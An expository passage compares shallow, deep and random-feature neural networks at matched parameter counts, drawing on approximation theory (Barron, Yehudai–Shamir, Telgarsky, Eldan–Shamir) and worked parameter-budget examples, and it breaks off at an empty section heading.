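# Does network architecture matter more than parameter count? Shallow, deep and random-feature networks compared at matched sizes

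## Parameters, depth and trained or fixed inner weights

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as the brightness values of an image, into an output, such as a score for each of ten possible labels. For a given input, the output depends on the network's parameters, which are the numbers inside it, and on how it combines them. Training adjusts some or all of the parameters until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Parameters are easy to count, and their number has become the usual measure of a network's size and a rough guide to its performance.

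Two networks with the same number of parameters can differ in depth and in how many of those parameters are trained. A network may have a single wide layer or a dozen narrow layers applied in sequence, and training may adjust every parameter or leave most of them at their random initial values. The question is whether these structural differences predict performance on new data better than parameter count does. The answer matters to anyone deciding what network to build with a fixed amount of memory or computation.

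### Units, layers and training

A network is made of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and one further number called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function called the activation function. The weights and the bias are parameters. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined as σ(z) = max(0, z), which returns zero for a negative sum and leaves a positive sum unchanged.

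A layer is a group of units that receive the same inputs, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer is the output layer, and those before it are hidden layers. Width is the number of units in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. The inner weights are the weights of the hidden layers.

The activation function must be nonlinear. Hanada (2026), a set of introductory lecture notes titled *Deep Learning for Physicists*, shows that a two-layer network without activation functions multiplies out to a single layer, so stacking such layers gains nothing. The notes also use the standard XOR example to show what a hidden layer adds. XOR of two binary inputs equals 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A single threshold unit can only divide the input plane along a straight line, and no straight line separates (0,1) and (1,0) from (0,0) and (1,1). Two ReLU units are enough,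 since σ(x₁ + x₂) − 2σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1) gives the right answer in all four cases. A network of this shape has nine parameters: four weights and two biases in the hidden layer, and two weights and one bias at the output.

Training requires a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones. The squared loss, for instance, averages the squared differences over the examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes, for every trainable parameter θ, the slope ∂J/∂θ, which is the rate at which the loss J would change if θ alone changed. It then replaces θ by θ − ε ∂J/∂θ, where the small number ε is the learning rate, and leaves fixed parameters unchanged. If ε is small enough, the loss falls at every step until the slopes vanish, which may happen at a local minimum rather than the lowest point overall. Most practical versions compute the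 slopes from a small random batch of examples, so each step takes far less computation.

The training error is the average loss on the examples used for fitting, but users care about the error on other data. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, define the test error as the expected loss on a new example from the same source, which for squared loss is R(f) = E[(y − f(x))²]. Experimenters can't compute this expectation exactly for real data, so they estimate it on a test set not used in training. To choose settings such as the learning rate, they use a third portion of the data, the validation set, because settings chosen on the test set would be fitted to it.

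A model with low training error can still have high test error. For example, a degree-five polynomial has six coefficients and can pass exactly through six data points, but it may swing far from the trend between and beyond them. This is called overfitting, and it is the traditional reason to be wary of large parameter counts. However, test error can fall again once the parameter count grows well past the point of exact fit. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) named this pattern double descent in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*.

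### Three kinds of model

The shallow trained network has one hidden layer, and training adjusts all of its weights. With H hidden units it computes

f(x) = c + Σₖ aₖ σ(wₖ · x + bₖ), with k running from 1 to H.

Here wₖ and bₖ are the inner weights and bias of hidden unit k, aₖ is the output layer's weight on that unit, and c is the output bias. With ten outputs, c and each aₖ are columns of ten numbers. Many authors, including Misiakiewicz and Montanari, call this a two-layer network because they count the output layer.

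The random-feature model can have exactly the same wiring. Its designer draws every wₖ and bₖ at random before seeing any data and never changes them. Each hidden unit is then a fixed function of the input, a feature φₖ(x) = σ(wₖ · x + bₖ), and the model is

f(x) = c + Σₖ aₖ φₖ(x),

in which training may change only the aₖ and c. The same idea goes by several names. *Statistical Inference with Ill-Conditioned Random Weight Neural Network Sieves* (2026) speaks of random weight neural networks, and *Solving Partial Differential Equations with Random Feature Models* (2025) lists random vector functional link networks and extreme learning machines as close relatives. Random features themselves began as a cheap approximation to kernel machines, an older family of methods that compare inputs through a fixed similarity function. Nor do the fixed weights have to form a single layer. *Adaptive-Distribution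 Randomized Neural Networks for PDEs* (2026) sets out a version with several random hidden layers in sequence, where a least-squares fit determines the output weights alone.

Fixing the inner weights makes training much easier because the output is then linear in the remaining parameters. The squared loss is therefore convex in those parameters, and gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. This guarantee no longer holds when the inner weights are trained too. Misiakiewicz and Montanari describe the resulting loss as highly non-convex, and they treat it as an open puzzle that gradient descent still tends to bring real networks close to the lowest possible loss. Training the inner weights also lets the hidden units adapt to the task, which is called feature learning and is not possible in a random-feature model.

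A deep network has two or more hidden layers, the convention that Hanada adopts while noting that some people reserve the word for much larger numbers. With three hidden layers the formula is

f(x) = A σ(W₃ σ(W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂) + b₃) + c.

Each W is a table of weights with one row per unit, each b is a list of biases, and σ acts on each entry of its input separately. Unless otherwise stated, training adjusts all the weights and biases. The second hidden layer takes the outputs of the first as its input and can combine simple patterns into more complicated ones, which is the informal argument for depth.

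### What a transformer layer contains

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Nearly all of them are transformers, which are deep networks with more elaborate layers. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (Zhong and Andreas, 2024) describes three stages in a transformer's computation. An embedding table assigns a list of numbers to each token and adds another list for its position in the text. A stack of layers then transforms these lists, and an unembedding table converts the result into a probability for each possible next token.

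Each transformer layer has two parts. The first, self-attention, moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value from the numbers at each position. It then compares the query at one position with the keys at the others, turns the results into positive shares that sum to one, and averages the values according to those shares. This lets a position use information from an earlier word that affects its meaning. Several of these calculations, called heads, run in parallel. In a model that generates text, no position can use information from later ones. The second part is a feed-forward network applied to each position separately. It has one hidden layer, so every transformer layer contains a small shallow network of the kind defined above.

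Two further devices keep deep networks trainable. A residual connection adds each part's input to its output, so information and gradients can pass straight through, and layer normalisation rescales the activations to a standard mean and spread. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), modern transformers can have dozens or even hundreds of layers.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the parameter count of such a model as N ≈ 12 × layers × width², where width is the length of the list of numbers at each position. In the standard design, attention accounts for four of the twelve parts and the feed-forward network for eight. The formula leaves out the embedding tables, which grow with the vocabulary and not with depth. A model with half the width can have four times as many layers with the same number of parameters.

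For language models, the counterpart of test error is validation loss, the average of −ln p over held-out text, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The loss is measured in nats. A loss of 3 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the correct token.

### One budget of 100,000 parameters

A small image task shows how much a comparison at matched sizes depends on which parameters are counted. The standard data sets MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing) both contain greyscale images of 28 × 28 pixels in ten classes, so a network for either has 784 inputs and ten outputs. The example assumes a budget of about 100,000 trainable parameters.

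A layer with m inputs and n units has (m + 1) × n parameters, because each unit has m weights and one bias. A shallow network with H hidden units therefore has 785H + 10(H + 1) parameters in total, the formula Belkin and colleagues use for their MNIST networks. With 125 hidden units, the total is 98,125 + 1,260 = 99,385 parameters, and one more unit would exceed the budget.

A network with three equal hidden layers of 100 units needs 785 × 100 = 78,500 parameters in the first layer, 101 × 100 = 10,100 in each of the next two, and 101 × 10 = 1,010 at the output, or 99,710 in all. At the same parameter count, going from one hidden layer to three reduces the width by only a fifth, because the first layer connects to all 784 inputs and holds most of the parameters in either design. On a task with few inputs, the reduction in width would be much larger.

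For the random-feature model, the budget applies only to the output layer, which has 10(F + 1) trainable parameters for F features. The budget therefore allows 9,999 features, which use exactly 100,000 parameters. Each feature also has 785 random numbers, which add 7,849,215 parameters, so the model has nearly 80 times as many parameters in total as either trained network.

If the models are matched by total size instead, the random-feature model has 125 features and the same architecture and number of parameters (99,385) as the shallow trained network, but training can change only 1,260 of its parameters.

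| | Shallow trained | Three hidden layers | Random features, trainable count matched | Random features, total count matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 125 | 300 | 9,999 | 125 |
| Trainable parameters | 99,385 | 99,710 | 100,000 | 1,260 |
| Total parameters | 99,385 | 99,710 | 7,949,215 | 99,385 |
| Multiplications per prediction | 99,250 | 99,400 | 7,939,206 | 99,250 |

The same gap appears in transformers when part of the network stays at its random starting values. Zhong and Andreas compare two copies of a small two-layer transformer. They train all 659,584 parameters in one copy, but only the 262,784 in the embedding and unembedding tables of the other.

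A comparison without any matching reveals little about structure. In *Do Larger Fully Connected Neural Networks Generalize Better?*, Jalili Torkamani, Hamid and Ishag (2026) trained two networks on Fashion-MNIST that resemble the ones above. The smaller had one hidden layer of 120 units and 95,410 parameters; the larger had hidden layers of 500, 300 and 60 units and 561,470 parameters. They trained each network with two learning rates, with and without a penalty on large weights. The larger network had the higher test accuracy in only one of the four settings. When they picked the best version of each by validation loss, the larger one scored 88.77% and the smaller 88.52%, a difference of 25 images in 10,000. Each result comes from a single training run, so a gap of this size could easily be chance. Even a large gap would have been hard to interpret, because the networks differ in depth,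 width and parameter count. Jalili Torkamani et al. acknowledge this and suggest comparing networks of approximately matched capacity next.

### What a comparison can hold equal

Researchers who want a fair comparison have several quantities to choose from:

- The trainable parameter count is the number of values that training may change. It is the figure that papers most often report for small networks.
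- The total parameter count also includes the values fixed at random. It governs how much memory the model needs, unless a program regenerates the random numbers each time it uses them.
- The number of units, or the width of each layer, fixes how many features the model has to work with. For the random-feature model and the shallow trained network, equal width means equal total count.
- Computation is the number of arithmetic operations, usually floating-point operations or FLOPs. One can match it per prediction or over the whole of training, and the two can diverge. A random-feature model can compute its features once per training example and store them, whereas a trained network has to recompute its hidden layers at every step.
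- The training data can be equal in the number of examples, and also in the number of times training passes over them.

In transformers, computation depends largely, but not entirely, on parameter count. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that a model with N parameters outside the embedding tables uses about 6N operations per training token, about 2N for the prediction and the rest for the gradients. Comparing queries with keys takes extra operations but no extra parameters, so longer texts increase computation without changing the parameter count.

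Studies commonly vary the size of each architecture and compare the resulting curves. *Rotational equivariance and locality in data-driven subgrid-scale closures* (2026), a study of models for fluid turbulence, varies the depth of some networks from one to eight hidden layers at a fixed width, varies the width of others at a fixed depth of four layers, and plots performance against the number of trainable parameters. This approach avoids relying on one arbitrary size, but it matches the networks only on parameter count. *Geometry-Constrained Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) warns that networks with equal parameter counts can differ in the resources needed for training, the effort spent tuning their settings, and their effective capacity. The choice of which quantity to match can change which model performs better.

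### Why the count became the measure of size

Part of the reason comes from statistics, where each additional coefficient gives a formula one more way to fit the data. Belkin and colleagues follow that tradition in equating the capacity of a class of functions with the number of parameters needed to specify a function in the class.

The evidence that parameter count matters is stronger for language models. Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers of many sizes and found that, with enough data, test loss falls in proportion to N^(−0.076), where N is the parameter count. Doubling the count therefore lowers the loss by only about 5%, and halving the loss would take roughly ten thousand times as many parameters. But the relation held over many orders of magnitude, which allowed developers to forecast the loss of a large model from small ones. The same study reported that performance depends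 "strongly on scale, weakly on model shape", where shape includes the balance of depth and width.

Parameter count also largely determines how much memory and computation a model needs in use. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, calls it the most basic descriptive metric of a language model and points out that the developers of the leading closed models almost always keep it secret. Nikolić estimates it by testing how well a model continues famous texts such as *Alice in Wonderland*. On 19 openly available models, a curve fitted to these scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the logarithm of size. That is good evidence that a model's behaviour reflects its size, but the test measures recall of text the models have probably seen many times, which is quite different from error on new data.

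One claim is that depth matters more than parameter count, so of two networks with equally many parameters, the one with more layers should have the lower test error. Another is that training the inner weights matters more than parameter count, so a network with trained inner weights should beat a random-feature model that has as many trainable parameters, or even many more parameters in total. The claims are separate because a deep network can have random inner weights, and a shallow network's inner weights can all be trained.

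Architecture matters more than parameter count if plausible changes of structure affect test error more than plausible changes of count. Finding one structural change that affects error at a fixed count is not enough, since a network with one unit per layer would do badly at any size. For language models, Kaplan and colleagues' curve allows an approximate comparison. A change of structure that lowers the loss by 5% has the same effect as doubling the parameters, and one that lowers it by 10% has the same effect as using about four times as many.

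## What networks with fixed random inner weights can represent

Even with unlimited data and perfect training, a model can be wrong if no setting of its trainable parameters reproduces the target, the true function from inputs to outputs. The error of the best possible setting is the approximation error, and more data cannot bring the test error below it. For a random-feature model, this minimum depends on how many of its fixed features it takes to build the target.

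### Trained units against functions fixed in advance

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved the classic result, which covers targets that do not oscillate too strongly. A Fourier transform breaks a function f of d inputs into waves, each with a frequency vector ω and an amplitude |f̂(ω)|. Barron measures the oscillation by

C = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω,

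the total amplitude of the waves, with each wave weighted by its frequency. If C is finite, then for every n there is a shallow network of n units whose root-mean-square error on a ball of radius r is at most 2rC/√n. The units are sigmoidal, meaning that their activation function goes from 0 at one extreme to 1 at the other. The number of inputs does not enter the exponent, so the guaranteed error falls as n^(−1/2) in ten dimensions or in a thousand.

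Barron's proof writes the target as an average over infinitely many units, then samples n of them at random. The sampling error shrinks as 1/√n, as it does in an opinion poll. However, the units must be sampled from a distribution of inner weights that depends on the target. Trained inner weights can follow this distribution, whereas those in a random-feature model are drawn from whatever distribution its designer chose.

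For functions fixed in advance, Barron proved a limit in the other direction. Take any n functions of d inputs, whether random units, polynomials or something else, and adjust only the weights of their sum. Some target with oscillation at most C then has a root-mean-square error on the unit cube of at least

κ · (C/d) · n^(−1/d),

where κ is a small constant that depends on neither n nor d.

The bound follows from counting cosine waves. Waves with different whole-number frequencies are orthogonal on the cube, so one wave does not help build another. Given 2n orthogonal waves, any weighted sum of n fixed functions must approximate at least one of them with a squared error of at least half that wave's squared size. In d dimensions, the number of waves up to a given frequency grows roughly as the d-th power of that frequency, so 2n waves are available at frequencies of order d · n^(1/d). A wave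 of that frequency can have an amplitude of about C divided by the frequency without breaking the limit on C, which gives the bound.

With ten inputs, the rates are n^(−1/2) for trained units and n^(−1/10) for fixed ones. Halving the error therefore takes 4 times as many trained units but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many fixed ones. The gap is nearly the same when counting trainable parameters instead of units. A network of 100 trained units has 1,201 parameters, and one of 400 units has 4,801. A random-feature model with 1,200 features would need about 1.2 million to halve its own worst-case error at this rate.

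Barron notes that the constant C can itself grow exponentially with d, in which case the theorem no longer guarantees a small error with a practical number of trained units. For many functions built from simple pieces, though, C grows only like d or √d. The theorem also proves that good inner weights exist without giving an efficient way to find them. Adding the units one at a time can achieve the same rate, but Barron knew of no algorithm that provably finds them in time polynomial in d.

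### The factor 1/d

The lower bound is weaker than its exponent suggests because it also includes the factor 1/d. With 100 inputs, it guarantees an error of only κC/100, even when the network has a single fixed function. For trained units on the cube, the upper bound is C/√n, after an improvement that Barron added in proof. This falls below C/100 only beyond 10,000 units, and since κ is well below 1, it takes still more units to fall below the lower bound. For smaller networks, the two bounds allow fixed and trained units to have the same error. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, similarly object that other worst-case bounds imply little when d is 100 and the network has a million units.

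The factor comes from the way the theorem scales its targets, and a different choice of targets removes it. Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, considers N orthogonal targets, each with a mean square of 1. Suppose a model forms weighted sums of r functions, picked at random or otherwise but without knowledge of the target, and its average squared error over the N targets is ε. Then

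r ≥ (1 − ε)N,

with no factor that shrinks as d grows.

Parity functions are one example. The parity of a set of binary inputs is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, so XOR is the parity of two inputs. Each subset of the inputs has its own parity function, so d inputs have 2^d of them, and they are orthogonal when their values are written as −1 and 1. With 20 inputs there are 1,048,576 parity functions, and approximating them with an average squared error of 0.1 takes at least about 944,000 fixed functions. A shallow network with suitable inner weights can represent any one of them with 20 ReLU units and 441 parameters. It does this by extending the formula for XOR to σ(s) − 2σ(s − 1) + 2σ(s − 2) − …, where s is the number of ones in the subset. Parity functions are also not extreme by Barron's measure, since C is at most πd for each of them.

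Parity is a better test of what a network can represent than of what it will learn in training. As Hsu notes, nobody knows an efficient way to learn parities from random examples with noisy labels, and researchers conjecture that there is none. A fair comparison needs a target that gradient descent can learn.

### A single ReLU unit as the target

Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, chose the simplest such target, a single ReLU unit σ(w* · x + b*) whose inputs are d independent standard normal numbers. Gradient methods can learn this target when they train a unit of the same form. The random-feature model is a weighted sum Σ uᵢ fᵢ(x) of r random features. Each feature may be any function of a random linear transformation of the input, within a generous limit on the function's size, so the theorem also covers the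 units of a deep network with random weights.

Networks with fixed random inner weights have difficulty even with a linear target w* · x, where w* has length 1. A sum of random linear features can only represent linear functions whose weight vectors lie in the span of the features' random weights. With at most d/2 features, this span almost certainly misses a large part of w*, so the squared error is at least 1/4. Learning w* directly takes d parameters and leaves no error.

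For the ReLU target the cost is exponential. If d is large enough, there is a bias b* such that, for every w* of length d³, a squared error of 1/50 or less requires

r · max|uᵢ| ≥ exp(cd) / (200d⁴),

with probability close to 1 over the random draw, where c is a positive constant. Either the number of features or the largest output weight must therefore grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Yehudai and Shamir conjecture that the condition on the output weights is unnecessary, so that the number of features alone would have to be exponential.

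The proof uses a zigzag wave that varies along one direction of the input space. If that direction is chosen at random, the wave's squared correlation with any function fixed beforehand is, on average, exponentially small in d. A weighted sum of random features can therefore approximate the wave only with exponentially many terms or exponentially large weights. But apart from a constant, the wave is itself a sum of 6d² + 1 ReLU units with the same direction and different biases. Since adding up approximations of these units would approximate the wave, at least one unit must also require exponentially many terms or exponentially large weights. The inputs and the random weights are distributed the same way in every direction, so the result holds for every w* of the same length.

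The theorem requires a very accurate approximation. With d = 100, the weighted sum w* · x has a standard deviation of one million, while a squared error of 1/50 corresponds to a typical error of 0.14. Yehudai and Shamir give a version for shorter weights, but the allowed error shrinks in proportion. A random-feature model of moderate size may still roughly approximate the unit, which would be enough for many purposes.

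### Units, parameters and polynomial degree

Ghorbani and colleagues calculated how accurate the rough approximation is. They assume that the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere of radius √d and that the inner weights of the random features point in uniformly random directions. If the number of features lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), and not too close to either, the model fits the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree ℓ and misses the rest. This result is exact in the limit of large d and holds for each given target, whereas the bounds above concern the worst target in a class.

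Counting coefficients makes this plausible. With 100 inputs, a linear function has 100 coefficients besides the constant, but there are 5,050 products of two inputs and 171,700 products of three. Random features aren't chosen to favor any of these products, so the model needs roughly as many features as there are products to fit an arbitrary combination of them.

When the target is a single ReLU unit without a bias, its linear part accounts for 73% of its variance in the limit of large d, and its quadratic part for another 23%. A random-feature model with between d and d² features therefore misses 27% of the variance, and one with between d² and d³ features misses about 3%. A trained network can represent this target exactly with one unit, and Ghorbani and colleagues point out that gradient descent on a single unit learns it efficiently. This agrees with the exponential lower bound, since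 a rough approximation needs relatively few random features but each further improvement multiplies that number by d or more.

Simulations show the same behaviour at ordinary sizes. Ghorbani and colleagues fitted random features to a quadratic target, the sum of the squares of half the inputs minus the sum of the squares of the other half, with 20 to 100 inputs. The model did no better than predicting a constant. A network with trained inner weights could have made the approximation error small with a number of units proportional to the number of inputs.

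A linearised network, also known as a neural tangent model, is the first-order approximation of a network around its starting weights. Misiakiewicz and Montanari derive it for a shallow network by working out how the output changes when each weight moves slightly. A small change in the output weight of unit i adds a multiple of σ(wᵢ · x), which is an ordinary random feature. A small change bᵢ in the unit's inner weights, a list of d numbers, adds a multiple of (bᵢ · x)σ′(wᵢ · x), where σ′ is the slope of the activation function. Linearising a network of N units therefore gives N random features and another Nd features from the inner weights. Under suitable conditions, the weights of a very wide network move so little during training that this approximation describes the network well.

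Ghorbani and colleagues studied only the Nd features from the inner weights. When the number of units N is between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), the linearised network fits polynomials up to degree ℓ + 1, one degree higher than a random-feature model with the same number of units, but it has d times as many trainable parameters. The table shows this comparison for 100 inputs, excluding biases.

| Model | Hidden units | Trainable parameters | Total parameters | What it can fit |
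|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 1,000 | 1,000 | 101,000 | Linear part |
| Linearised network | 1,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 | Up to degree 2 |
| Random features | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10,100,000 | Up to degree 2 |
| Shallow trained network | 1,000 | 101,000 | 101,000 | No fixed limit on degree |

The degrees come from the limit of large d, and at d = 100 the steps between them are gradual. Even so, Ghorbani and colleagues find no difference in approximation error between the linearised network and the random-feature model at equal trainable parameter count, so the linearised network's advantage disappears once the random-feature model also has 100,000 trainable parameters. The linearised network still needs far less memory and computation, because the random-feature model has to evaluate 100 times as many units.

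Among models that are linear in their trainable parameters, the number of those parameters governs the approximation error, at least when neither the input distribution nor the random weight distribution has a preferred direction. This does not hold for the shallow trained network, which has almost the same number of trainable parameters, because its inner weights can move far enough to align with the directions that matter for the target.

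Having too few examples limits these models in the same way as having too few units. Ghorbani and colleagues let the number of units grow without limit, which turns both linear models into kernel methods, and limited the number of examples n. If n lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), and again not too close to either, these methods fit at most a degree-ℓ polynomial approximation of the target. The cubic target x₁³ − 3x₁ depends on a single input, yet with d = 100 a kernel method needs on the order of a million examples to do better than a constant. The same holds for linearised networks of any depth with the usual random starting weights, so extra layers do not help as long as the weights stay near their starting values.

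### Training a fraction of the units

Between the random-feature model and the fully trained network lie networks in which some hidden units are trainable and the others keep their random weights. He, Lao and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks*, asked how the error depends on the trainable proportion P. All output weights remain trainable, so P = 0 gives the random-feature model. For a shallow network with m units, they prove that the squared approximation error is at most a constant times

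[(P/κ₁ + (1 − P)/κ₀) · m / log(m/δ)]^(−α),

with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draws. The exponent α is larger for smoother classes of targets. The constants κ₀ and κ₁ are upper limits on how badly the distribution of inner weights suits the targets, for the fixed and the trainable units respectively, and a perfect match has the value 1. The proof sets κ₁ = 1 by letting the trainable units follow the ideal distribution. In the bound, one trained unit is therefore worth κ₀ fixed ones.

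The main example has ReLU units, inputs on a sphere in d = 5 dimensions and an initialisation scale of 10, which makes the random biases ten times as large, relative to the weights, as the class of targets requires. The formulas give α = 7/4 and κ₀ = 4√2 × 10 × 6/5 ≈ 67.9. When a fraction P of the units is trained, the bound is (1 + 66.9P)^(−1.75) times the bound for a random-feature model of the same width. Training every unit lowers the bound to 0.0006 of the random-feature value. Training 4.1% of them, or 41 units in 1,000, lowers it to about 0.1 of that value, which is 90% of the total reduction.

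That figure is less impressive than it sounds. A bound of 0.1 is still about 160 times as high as one of 0.0006, so most of the relative improvement comes in the last 10% of the reduction. The percentage also depends on a generous choice of κ₀. He and colleagues prove that the true mismatch at this scale lies between about 17 and 34, and using those values in the same formula raises the required proportion to between 16% and 8%.

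The bound allows a comparison at equal parameter count. In five dimensions, a trained unit has seven trainable parameters (five inner weights, a bias and an output weight) and a fixed unit has one. At initialisation scale 10, a trained unit is worth at least 17 fixed ones, so trained units do better per trainable parameter. At scale 1, where the random weights follow the distribution that defines the targets, κ₀ is at most 6.8, so fixed units do at least as well per trainable parameter. At equal total parameters, trained units do better in both cases, because a fixed unit also stores seven numbers. These comparisons rely on an upper bound, which actual errors need not follow.

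He and colleagues also trained networks with up to 15 layers, counting the output layer, on three functions of one or two inputs, repeating each configuration 21 times. In most configurations, the loss fell sharply when a few units in each layer became trainable, and further gains were smaller. In a five-layer network with 64 units per hidden layer and GELU activations (a smooth relative of ReLU), the average loss on the two-input function was 0.172 with no trainable hidden units and 0.00159 with one unit in 32 trainable. This was 99% of the reduction from full training, but full training brought the loss down to 0.00000424, 375 times lower. On a rapidly oscillating function, training the same proportion of units gave 74% of the full reduction with GELU and 49% with tanh, which is also smooth.

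These are training errors, measured on the same grid of points the networks were fitting. They are evidence about what partly trained networks can represent and what the optimiser finds within 12,000 steps, but they do not measure test error.

In one experiment, He and colleagues kept 32 trainable units in each of five hidden layers and added 224 fixed random units to each layer, which cut the training loss by 94%. But this also gave each trainable unit beyond the first layer 256 inputs instead of 32, raising the trainable parameter count from 4,321 to 33,217. The comparison therefore does not separate the value of random units from the value of additional trainable parameters.

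### When random features are enough

Training the inner weights helps little when the input has few dimensions. Barron's rates for trained and fixed units differ only when there are three or more inputs. With three inputs, halving the error takes 8 times as many units if the inner weights are fixed, compared with 4 times as many if they are trained.

Fixed functions also do better when the target is smooth. If all the target's derivatives of order s have finite mean square, suitable fixed functions reach an error of order n^(−s/d), which equals the trained rate of n^(−1/2) when s = d/2. This requires five derivatives with ten inputs and 392 with the 784 inputs of the image tasks. Schavemaker (2025), in *Does the Barron space really defy the curse of dimensionality?*, argues that trained networks benefit from smoothness as well. Functions with finite C may have few ordinary derivatives, but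 they are smooth in a less familiar sense that suits shallow networks. On this view, the good rate for trained units depends as much on the choice of targets as on training.

Low-degree polynomials are another favourable case. Yehudai and Shamir prove that a shallow network can learn them by behaving essentially as a random-feature model. For a fixed degree, the number of units in their bound grows polynomially with the input dimension d, though the exponent is very large.

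The distribution from which the inner weights are sampled matters most. Yehudai and Shamir show that if the target is an average of random units, weighted by a function g of their inner weights with |g| at most B, then r random features reach an error of order B/√r. Trained units have the same rate, but B is large when the sampling distribution is badly matched to the target. *Statistical Inference with Ill-Conditioned Random Weight Neural Network Sieves* improves the exponent slightly when g is smooth. It also cites a 2024 result by Braun and co-authors, in which the guaranteed error falls at the same rate with the number of examples for a shallow network trained by gradient descent and a random-feature model. Each added unit helps less, though, because the new features become increasingly redundant.

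The model can fail to approximate a target at any width if its random weights come from a poor distribution. *On the Approximation Lower Bound for Neural Nets with Random Weights* (Sonoda, Li and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the weights come from a bounded range, some smooth targets keep a positive error however many units the model has. The paper measures error over the whole of space, which is a severe standard. Enough random features can approximate any reasonable function on a bounded region in a fixed dimension. Sonoda and colleagues also trained many networks by gradient descent on the function sin 2πx and plotted the resulting weights. The weights clustered in a ten-pointed star, and a direct calculation from the target gave the same shape, so training had moved the weights towards the distribution that suited the target.

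A designer who knows something about the target can choose that distribution by hand, as Ghorbani and colleagues suggest for targets that depend on only a few directions in the input space. If only five of 100 inputs matter, and the random weights involve only those five, the network has to fit 15 products of two inputs instead of 5,050, and 35 products of three instead of 171,700. Without such knowledge, training has to find the relevant directions from the data. Gradient descent provably does this when the target is a single unit, but in 2020 Ghorbani and colleagues knew of no general proof for targets that depend on several directions.

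## What depth adds at the same number of parameters, in theory

For some functions, a deep network needs far fewer parameters than a shallow one. A network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region, but it may need a very large number of units. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) traces the approximation result to several nearly simultaneous proofs from 1989.

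### The sawtooth

Telgarsky (2015), in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*, built a simple example from the tent map, a function that rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the interval [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second half. Two ReLU units produce it:

m(x) = 2σ(x) − 4σ(x − 1/2), for x between 0 and 1.

Applying the map to its own output gives m(m(x)). As x goes from 0 to 1/2, m(x) goes from 0 to 1, so m(m(x)) traces a complete tent. It traces another as x goes from 1/2 to 1, which makes four straight pieces. Each further application doubles the number of pieces, so ten applications in all give 1,024. A network with ten hidden layers of two units each computes this sawtooth. It has 61 parameters, with 4 in the first hidden layer, 6 in each of the other nine and 3 at the output.

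In a network with one hidden layer, each ReLU unit bends at a single point, and a sum of units can bend only where one of them does. The sawtooth has 1,023 bends, so the network needs at least 1,023 units and 3 × 1,023 + 1 = 3,070 parameters, 50 times as many as the deep network.

At the same size of 61 parameters, a network with one input and one hidden layer has 20 hidden units, as many as the deep network, but it can produce only 21 straight pieces. Telgarsky converts such counts into minimum classification errors. If 1,024 evenly spaced points are labeled alternately 0 and 1, the deep network's sawtooth passes through every label, so it makes no errors. A function with t straight pieces mislabels at least a fraction (n − 4t)/3n of n such points, which is 31% for the shallow network.

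This is because adding two functions at most adds their numbers of pieces, while composing them can multiply those numbers. Intermediate depths therefore also save many parameters. Two hidden layers of 32 units produce the same sawtooth with 1,153 parameters, and five layers of four units do it with 93. Telgarsky also points out that the ten steps are identical, so a recurrent network, which applies the same weights repeatedly, can produce the sawtooth. It would need to store only the seven parameters of a single tent map.

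Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, extended the result to shallower networks of any depth. For every k there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2^k units can approximate to within an average distance of 1/64. The shallower network's limit of 2^k units exceeds the deep network's size only when k is at least 13. At k = 13, the deep network has 4,402 layers and the shallower one has at most 13. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a sharper version in which the deep network's size grows as k² instead of k³.

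### One extra layer with many inputs

The sawtooth has a single input and extremely steep slopes. Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, found a less steep target with d inputs that takes exponentially more width to approximate with one hidden layer than with two. The target is approximately radial, meaning it depends almost entirely on the length of the input vector. In a network with two hidden layers, the first can approximate the square of each input, and the sum of these squares is the squared length. The second layer then applies a function of one variable to that sum. A width that grows as d^(19/4) is enough for this. Every network with one hidden layer and width up to c · e^(cd) has a mean squared error of at least c, where c is a positive constant. This lower bound holds for almost any activation function and for weights of any size.

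The proof uses the fact that each unit in a single hidden layer varies along only one direction of the input. Eldan and Shamir chose an input distribution so that, after weighting by it, the network's Fourier transform lies inside narrow tubes, one for each unit. The target's Fourier transform spreads over all directions, and covering them in high dimensions takes exponentially many tubes.

*Depth Separation for Neural Networks* (Daniely, 2017) gives a shorter proof for an explicit target, sin(πd³ x·x′), where x and x′ are random unit vectors with d entries each. If no weight exceeds 2^d, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units needs at least 2^(c·d log d) units to approximate the target closely, for some constant c. A network with two hidden layers can reach any error ε with a width of 16πd⁵/ε. This width is polynomial in d, but for d = 10 and ε = 0.1 the formula gives about 50 million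 units, so the theorem is much more informative about growth with d than about networks of ordinary size.

### Capacity at a fixed count

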